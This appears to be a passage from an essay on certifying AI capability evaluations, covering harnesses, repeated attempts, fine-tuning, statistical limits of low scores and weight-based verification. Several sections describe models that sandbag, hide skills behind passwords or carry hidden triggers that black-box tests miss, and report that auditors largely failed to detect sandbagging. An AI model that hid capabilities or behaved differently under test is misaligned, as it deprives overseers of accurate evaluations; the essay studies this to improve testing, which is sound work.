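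*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when lost memory matters. It gave GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, 200 short exercises in which the model saw a fact early and needed it much later. With the full record, the model always succeeded. When the harness dropped old turns but let the model look the fact up again, it still succeeded every time but took extra steps. When it could not look the fact up, it got only 15 of the 200 exercises right, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing randomly among the ten options.

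He then changed the Standard harness into the Adapter piece by piece, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | yes | no | 9.2 |
| summarised | yes | no | 63.1 |
| summarised | no | no | 36.3 |
| summarised | no | yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and a one-sentence invitation to take notes together closed most of the gap without any private reasoning. These figures are rough. Lencevicius counted one run for each combination and game, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. He also chose games in which the Adapter was already known to help. Better memory helped less on another game, where the score rose only from 6 to 14 across all four versions.

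Neither of Astra's two scores is wrong. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, while the Adapter comes closer to the best Astra can do. But it is misleading to compare one model's Adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

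A certificate that identified only the weights and the benchmark would be consistent with either of Astra's scores, so it would also need to include a fingerprint of the harness. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because OpenAI does not let the foundation read the private reasoning that the Adapter carries from move to move. The proof could take this reasoning as secret input and show that the harness handled it as specified.

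### Longer reasoning

In the Standard harness, increasing Astra's reasoning effort from "low" to "max" raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the Adapter, the same change added less than a point. An evaluator who had tested reasoning effort only in the Adapter would have concluded that it hardly mattered. The gain from one factor can depend heavily on the others, so an evaluator cannot find the best combination by improving each factor separately.

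Extra reasoning can also let a weaker model match or beat a stronger one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (word pieces). In another case, a method for spending more computation on each answer let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

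### Repeated attempts

Someone who can recognise a good answer can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the probability of at least one success in $k = 100$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The model would score about 1% on a test that allows one attempt at each task, but a user who made up to 100 attempts at each task would succeed about 63% of the time.

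The user needs a reliable way to recognise success. Suppose a checking program accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are correct, the program accepts those 100 and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. It is easy to check whether software breaks into a test machine, but checking a recipe for a dangerous chemical takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks of work.

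In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56% at least once, more than the 43% that the best system at the time solved with one attempt.

The gain was still far smaller than the formula suggests. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. The model needed 250 attempts because it solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition helps most with the problems in between. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 1% however many times it tries.

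Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often follows a curve of the form

$$c(k)=\exp\!\left(-a\,k^{-b}\right)$$

Putting such a curve through the two results above gives $a \approx 1.84$ and $b \approx 0.21$, which predicts about 65% after 1,000 attempts and 76% after 10,000. Two points can't show whether the curve fits, so these predictions are only illustrations, but they suggest that progress would continue slowly without a clear stopping point.

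Attempts in the real world can also affect one another. A bank that notices one attempted fraud may block the next ninety-nine, and a failed experiment uses up materials. Repeated attempts are most dangerous when each one uses few resources and others can't see it, as when someone searches a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer.

### Light fine-tuning and compute-equivalent gain

Fine-tuning that takes little compute also counts as elicitation, even though it changes the weights, because anyone with a copy of them can do it. One common method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of two tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table.

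It is hard to compare fine-tuning with a search engine or a better prompt, because each helps with different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a shared unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Let $P(c)$ be the score of a model trained with $c$ operations, and let $P^{+}(c)$ be its score with the enhancement. The gain $G$ is the number that satisfies

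$$P(G\,c)=P^{+}(c)$$

Suppose that scores on some task rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a tool adds 7 points. Then the tool raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by $G = 10^{0.7} \approx 5$.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating new training data. Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform on a particular task like one trained with 5·10²⁵ or even 2·10²⁶, while a complete and correct count of its training compute rose by less than 1%.

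These figures come from results published in 2023 or earlier, not new experiments. Multiplying them can also overstate the combined gain. Two enhancements worth a factor of 5 each may be worth only slightly more than 5 together if they fix the same weakness, as Astra's reasoning effort and its harness seem to do. The unit also assumes that scores rise steadily with training compute, which isn't true of many tasks. The unit is most useful as a warning about how large a safety margin a compute limit needs.

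### Gains after the test

Goemans and colleagues argue that much of a system's improvement now comes from outside the base model. They call the improvement from using more computation to produce an answer, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts, inference gain. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

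Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have and therefore cannot test. A government might combine a model with secret knowledge of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues concede that the effect is hard to estimate, but cite evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

They suggest that developers worry less about a model's absolute limit and ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This fits the definition of capability as a maximum within a budget $B$, except that the budget now includes time, skilled people and special assets as well as money. A developer could set up one test of what a lone amateur could elicit with $1,000 and a month, and another for a criminal group with $1 million and a year. Each test would be a definite computation,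 or a set of signed results, that a proof could cover. It would also be clear which attackers the certificate applies to.

The weakness is that the same budget buys more as time passes. A harness that costs $500,000 to develop is out of reach for someone with $10,000 until its makers publish it, after which it is nearly free. Write $\mathrm{cost}_d(e)$ for the cost of procedure $e$ on date $d$. If costs only fall, then for any later date $d'$

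$$\{e:\mathrm{cost}_d(e)\le B\}\ \subseteq\ \{e:\mathrm{cost}_{d'}(e)\le B\}$$

The capability of a fixed set of weights is the maximum over a set of procedures, so adding procedures can raise it but not lower it. A proof issued on date $d$ covers the procedures written into it, and its result never changes.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% on 9 July 2026. OpenAI published better settings for the model on 29 July, twenty days later. A proof of the first score would still have been valid then, but it would have been a bad guide to what the model could do. OpenAI's own products already used both settings, so the improvement required no new invention.

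A regulator could address the timing problem by giving certificates an expiry date and requiring new tests whenever a much better method appears. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch public leaderboards and software repositories for such methods. The published fingerprint would let the regulator ask for a new proof about exactly the same weights. But a developer who has already released the weights for anyone to download can't withdraw them after a worrying new result. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that a developer can anticipate everything later users will find, even with a well-chosen budget.

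### The base model as the main constraint

A serious objection is that all these methods depend on the model they start from. Nobody can turn a very weak model into an expert hacker with a clever prompt. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the most impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the base model determines how much these methods can achieve, testing it and limiting its training would still guard against most of the danger.

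ARC-AGI-3 offers good evidence for this. With the same Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored close to 100% on the semi-private ones. In later results, up to 20 November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, while the small models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored below 3%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either harness, so these later figures don't show how much of each score came from the model and how much from the harness.

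Claude Opus 5's results point the other way. Its official score is 30.2%, but Strands Agents claims the same model scores 99.95% with its open-source harness, and TNW reports that the model cleared every level with a harness by Nvidia. The Strands figure is self-reported, and anyone who builds a harness can study the public games first, so part of the gain may not carry over to new games. But if these results are even roughly right, changing only the harness moved Opus 5 from far behind Astra to about the same level.

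A better model can also make scaffolds more useful, so the objection is wrong to treat the base model and elicitation as competitors. Goemans and colleagues observe that as models improve, simple tools add less, while complex systems with many tools and steps can add more. They also argue that even if the frontier model sets the highest level anyone can reach, elicitation matters because it lets more people reach a dangerous level with cheaper models. In the SWE-Bench Pro comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 in the added harness scored 81.1%, the same as the newer Fable model without it. That result doesn't show how much the harness added to what Opus 4.8 could already do, but it shows that the older model was good enough for that test.

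The objection therefore holds for large differences between models. A model that fails at every step of an attack, even with good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to become dangerous because someone finds a better harness. The objection is much weaker for a model that completes some of the steps. A regulator could require such a model to score well below the danger level, but would have to base the margin on past gains on other tasks. Those gains have varied widely. An added harness raised Fable's score on SWE-Bench Pro by about 1 point, while a better harness raised Opus 4.5's score in biological data analysis by 23 points and two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the puzzle games by 25 points.

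## What does a low score prove?

However large a safety margin a regulator sets, somebody has to measure the score first, and the score a developer would most like to certify is a low one. High and low scores are not equally strong evidence. Suppose a model counts as dangerous once its expected score on some class of tasks reaches a level $\tau$. Write $s(e)$ for its expected score with elicitation procedure $e$, and $B$ for the budget. The two claims someone might want to prove are

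$$\text{present:}\quad \text{for some } e \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(e)\le B,\quad s(e)\ge\tau$$

$$\text{absent:}\quad \text{for every } e \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(e)\le B,\quad s(e)<\tau$$

For the first claim, one procedure that works is enough. The second requires ruling out every affordable procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

### What one success establishes

Zero-knowledge proofs are well suited to showing that a model can do something. A developer could prove that its committed model wrote a program that breaks into a specified test machine, while keeping the prompt, the tools and the model's output secret. This could help convince another government that a danger is real. No similar evidence is known for the claim that a model can't do something, since a list of failed attempts doesn't show that every attempt would fail.

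Even a real success is evidence of a capability only if the capability came from the model rather than the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Likewise, completing an attack program is little evidence of capability if the prompt already contained most of the program.

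A score is a lower bound on capability only if the task is absent from the training data and the scoring is sound. If the grading software wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts, so someone should inspect any attempt that passes.

One genuine success in 100 independent attempts shows that the model can do the task, but not how reliably. With 95% confidence, it shows only that the success rate is at least about 0.05%.

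### No successes in 100 attempts

Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recalls. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ for which this still happens at least 5% of the time is

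$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, $-\ln(\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, and $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts, which might be enough for a patient attacker.

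Evaluators can easily miss this because the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when the score is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) criticizes that formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for suggesting certainty where there is none. Exact methods avoid this problem and need relatively few tasks. If a model fails 59 fresh tasks in a row, its success rate on tasks of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score, needed 738 tasks for a margin of 5 points.

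The limit also depends on the grading and on whether the attempts are independent. If the grader rejects half of all correct answers, the 3% becomes 6%. Suppose the model attempts each of ten tasks ten times, and either can or cannot do a given task. The hundred attempts then count as only ten trials, and the model may be able to do up to 26% of tasks of this kind.

A single total can also hide how little evidence there is about each danger. If the 100 attempts cover 20 kinds of attack with five attempts each, the limit for any one kind is 45%. Making 100 attempts at every kind would lower each limit to 3%, but any of the 20 limits could be wrong. For all 20 to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise to just under 6%.

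However many attempts fail with a plain prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt.

### Conditions that tests rarely meet

These limits also assume that the tests resemble the situations that matter. A self-driving car may pass thousands of tests that include hardly any snow, then spend every winter in the mountains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce systems whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition, or trigger. The trigger appears in a test with probability $\varepsilon$ and in real use with a higher probability $\delta$. Without the trigger, an unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one.

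If each test has probability $\varepsilon$ of containing the trigger, the chance that $m$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, $m=\ln(20)/\varepsilon$ tests are enough, which is approximately the rule of three solved for the number of tests. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 2,996 tests. If the system misbehaves only half the time when the trigger is present, the evaluator needs about twice as many tests for the same chance of seeing the misbehavior.

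Srivastava then asks how accurately an evaluator can estimate $R$, the system's average loss in real use. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the harm from one response. Let $L$ be the difference between the expected loss with the trigger and without it. For a passive evaluator, who draws $m$ test inputs at random and sees only the outputs,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

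The error here is the average distance between the estimate and the true $R$ for whichever system, safe or unsafe, the evaluator estimates less accurately. Suppose $\delta=0.5$, $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=100$. The unsafe system does harm half the time in use, but there is a 90% chance that all 100 tests miss the trigger, in which case the evaluator cannot tell the two systems apart. Any method of estimating $R$ therefore has an average error of at least 11 percentage points for one of them.

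An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava makes this useless by scattering the triggers among all possible inputs with no pattern to follow, so that every new question has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one. The bound becomes

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, the guaranteed error is only about 0.02 percentage points. The probability $\delta$ no longer appears because triggers scattered in this way are as rare in use as in testing. We therefore learn little from the bound about average harm, though a system that fails on 0.1% of a billion requests still fails a million times.

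Srivastava also shows that a system could have triggers that the holder of a secret key can produce every time but that nobody else can find in practice. This relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the evaluator being unable to run the system's internal check separately. Cryptography, which can protect a developer's weights, could therefore also hide a dangerous behaviour from tests.

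A white-box evaluator can also look inside the model with a probe, a program that tries to detect the trigger from the model's internal activity. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. Its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate $R$ to within $\varepsilon_R$ with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, Srivastava states that it is enough to have

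$$m\ \ge\ \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and as many from testing. For $\gamma=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_R=\eta=0.05$, that is about 62,000 of each. Unlike the other two results, this gives a number that suffices, not a minimum, and nobody has inputs from real use before a model's release.

The white-box formula may also be unreliable. Its proof appears in a single-author preprint and still contains abandoned attempts at the calculation. The proof also counts every test input towards the average loss on flagged inputs, although the probe will flag few of them if the trigger is rare. The number of test inputs needed could therefore be much larger than the formula gives.

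Srivastava acknowledges that all these bounds concern models built to be hard to test, and that they don't imply ordinary training produces such models. If a real model's failures cluster together, an evaluator who follows up on slightly odd answers may find them much sooner than the adaptive bound suggests.

Applying the results to capability is also an inference, because Srivastava's $R$ is an average over real use, so it is closer to propensity. The argument about missing a trigger still applies fairly well. If one in 1,000 of the procedures an evaluator might try brings out a skill, 100 random choices will miss it 90% of the time. Good evaluators don't choose procedures at random, so they would probably miss it less often. The error bounds don't apply to capability, because capability depends on the best procedure, no matter how rarely anyone uses it.

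### Forecasting from near misses

An evaluator can learn more from a run of failures by measuring how close each one came to success. A prompt that usually produces a refusal might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Two models may both score zero on 1,000 prompts, even though the highest elicitation probability among them is one in 10,000 for one model and one in a trillion for the other.

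Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They fit a curve of the form

$$-\ln Q(n)=k\,n^{-v}$$

to the ten highest values in the test, where $k$ and $v$ are constants, and extend it to larger $n$. It has the same shape as the curve that Brown and colleagues found for repeated attempts at programming problems. For example, if $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000, the curve predicts about 0.2% for $Q(10{,}000)$ and 1.7% for $Q(100{,}000)$. A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer to each would almost certainly have found nothing.

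A test of the method used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they would make a developer feel safer than it should.

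Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

A developer could also certify how close a model came to producing harmful text. The probability of a given text comes from a single forward pass, so a circuit could prove the ten highest probabilities without revealing the harmful text. This would be more informative than proving a score of zero. However, Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, while a popular model may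 answer billions of requests. Their method can help predict the effect of more prompts of the same kind, but not what a new tool or a better scaffold would add.

### Searching for skills that researchers have hidden

To find out how much a test misses, researchers need models whose true capability they know. One approach is to train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can measure the full skill with the password, then see how much of it other methods recover without the password.

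Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 with language models of about 7 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the models on tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others.

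The cases where fine-tuning failed to recover a hidden skill matter more for judging a low score. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the fine-tuned model outperformed that weak model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations didn't recover the full skill.

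They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations as long as someone can recognize a correct answer. It often worked, but only if the model already succeeded occasionally. On difficult mathematics, the model gave almost no correct answers at first, so there was little to reward. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with a skill beyond human experts, because nobody could write good demonstrations of it.

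Models can also sandbag (deliberately underperform) or behave differently when they recognize a test, and a valid proof of the resulting score would not reveal this. In a later experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid a skill on at least one test, and another team had to identify those two.

The searchers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that hid a skill and wrongly suspecting all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. Prompting was especially misleading because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score. Examining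 internal activity worked better, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which the performance of detectors based on internal activity varied between models and generalized poorly.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden skills than at showing that they had been hidden. Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in both models, though the researchers confirmed this for one model only after the contest, because the searchers ran out of time. That model's score rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The same kind of training raised an honest model's score on science questions by 10 points, so a big improvement is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters to someone who wants an upper limit, because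 the higher score counts whatever the reason for it.

The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on other tasks failed to recover a skill that a model hid on only one test, and training against refusals didn't help. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding skill in a dangerous laboratory procedure would therefore need an expert to demonstrate that procedure or a very similar one.

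Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on demonstrations of the test tasks before relying on its score. But their evidence comes from ten models, one team of searchers and tests with clear right answers. They also warn that skills hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than skills a model hides on its own. Their results support training as part of a good test, but they don't show how often training would fail to reveal skills that nobody had deliberately hidden.

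### A trial that found no significant difference

A low score is even harder to interpret when it measures what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

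Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main outcome. Four people with access to the models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). Someone summarizing the study briefly could accurately write that the models gave no significant help.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The rate without the models turned out to be 6.6%. Given that rate, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

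The results for individual tasks look less reassuring. On growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some improvement at about 86%.

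They added this combined analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than one planned from the start. Still, the upper end of its range suggests that an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for novices like these, with those models and that training. Regulators want this kind of upper limit, though this one applies to a narrow set of conditions.

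The participants may also have left much of the models' ability unused. They had four hours of general training, and 40% never uploaded an image, although seeing what has gone wrong is an important part of laboratory work. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, so better prompts might not have fixed everything. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

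A cryptographic proof could have confirmed the count of four out of 77, but it wouldn't have reduced the uncertainty about how much the models helped. The trial already assigned people to groups with a tamper-evident procedure that used a public source of random numbers, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

### What makes a low score more convincing

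How much a low score should reassure anyone depends on how often a dangerous model would get one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, as judged before the test, and $\beta$ the probability that a dangerous model would still score low. If harmless models always score low, the probability that the model is dangerous after a low score is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+1-\pi}$$

If $\pi$ is 20%, a low score on a test that misses half of all dangerous models lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to 11%, while a low score on a test that misses 5% lowers it to about 1%. In Hong and colleagues' trial, $\beta$ was about 64% if "dangerous" means doubling the odds of success, so the result should have lowered a reader's estimate from 20% to about 14%.

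An experiment can provide information about $\beta$ that a proof of the score cannot. The developer could plant known skills in some copies of the model and have evaluators search for those skills without knowing which copies contain them. Committing to the copies and the answer key beforehand would prevent the developer from changing either later. If the evaluators found the skill in all 20 planted copies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate would still be 14%, by the same calculation as for a model that fails 20 tasks in a row. Naturally occurring skills may be harder to elicit than planted ones, so this bound is probably optimistic.

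Searching harder also lowers $\beta$. The evaluators can fine-tune the model on expert demonstrations, give it the best available tools, test it on tasks that the developer saw only after committing to the weights, and report the highest score. A second team helps most if it works differently. Two teams that each miss half of all dangerous models will together miss a quarter if their mistakes are independent, but close to half if they use the same harness and prompts.

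Failure on easier tasks is stronger evidence of inability than failure on the full dangerous activity. Suppose that a model, after all this effort, solves none of 300 fresh tasks that an expert finishes in ten minutes, and that the dangerous activity requires such steps. Its success rate on the easy steps is then below about 1%, and a small improvement in prompting is unlikely to let it complete the whole activity. A model that completes every step except the last might also score zero on the full activity, but a developer would be wise to treat it as if it could already finish.

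## Can dangerous capabilities be read from the weights instead?

Capability tests check a model's answers to particular prompts. But the weights determine its response to every prompt, so someone who holds them should be able to calculate what the model can do without guessing the right prompt. A proof circuit could then run that calculation on the secret weights and certify the result. Nobody knows how to do this calculation for a large model, although it has not been shown to be impossible for ordinary models.

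### Checking every prompt

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1951, seems to rule out reading dangerous capabilities from a model's weights. It says that no procedure can correctly answer a question about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a certain sentence, for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard.

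The theorem doesn't apply to a language model on its own, because the model reads prompts of limited length. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model, run without randomness, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. In principle, someone could run it on every possible prompt and write down the answers.

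There are far too many prompts to test one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 pieces. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10²⁰ prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁸. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that any method that relies only on querying the model must, in the worst case, query it on every input. A practical method therefore has to handle huge groups of inputs at once.

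Examining a model's weights can sometimes reveal dangerous capabilities, but some models are very hard to analyse this way. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies idealised transformers in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. It shows that small transformers of this kind can count to $2^{2^N}$, which is already about 10³⁰⁸ for $N=10$. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be of similar length. It is possible to decide whether one of these transformers accepts any text at all, but under standard assumptions the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. This result allows texts of any length and covers transformers built to be difficult, so an ordinary trained model may be much easier to analyse.

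Rice's theorem does apply once a model has unlimited memory. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, to an external memory and, without changing its weights, prompted it to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can imitate a universal Turing machine without external memory if it can write an unlimited amount of text. Suppose such a system runs a program $P$ and prints attack instructions only if $P$ stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the instructions will appear could also determine whether any program $P$ will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

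Even here, the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that it rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but doesn't rule out an answer about a particular program. Melo and colleagues add that developers could build systems from parts proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always stops. The capability $C(M,T,B)$ also has a budget $B$, and any computer run within that budget takes limited time and memory, so the difficulty is the number of cases to check.

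### Giving "dangerous" a precise meaning

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. A computer can't check the claim "No prompt of up to 1,000 word pieces makes this model write a workable recipe for a nerve agent" without a rule that sorts every possible text into workable recipes and everything else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the similar case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, may work in normal use but fail when someone tries to get around it.

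Some dangerous skills are easier to define. For example, the question "Does the program gain administrator access to this test machine within an hour?" has a clear answer, although it covers only one machine.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model will give an unacceptable answer to a prompt. Sampling can only estimate this probability. Somebody must first supply a rule, in the form of a program that marks each complete answer as acceptable or not. The verifier then explores the possible answers as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a total of 20%, the remaining 10% could be either, so the probability of an unacceptable answer is between 20% and 30%.

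Wadhwa and colleagues tested this method on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using rules for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, it certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method. Mathematical guarantees about large language models are therefore possible, although each one covers a single prompt.

Long answers are harder to cover. If a model gave the most probable word piece a probability of 90% at each of 1,000 steps, even its most probable answer would have a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the software would have to explore an enormous number of answers to narrow the range. To make claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts at random from a chosen distribution, so the result has the same limits as any other test on a sample. They also say that harmfulness has no complete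 formal definition and that their guarantees hold only relative to the rule.

### What verifiers can prove about small networks

Verification tools for other kinds of neural network can cover a whole range of inputs in one proof. The basic method is to work out how large or small each intermediate result could be. The six-weight network introduced at the beginning computes $h_1=\max(2x_1-x_2,0)$, $h_2=\max(-x_1+x_2,0)$ and $y=h_1+4h_2$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 3, then $h_1$ is at most 6 and $h_2$ is at most 3, so $y$ is at most $6+4\cdot 3=18$.

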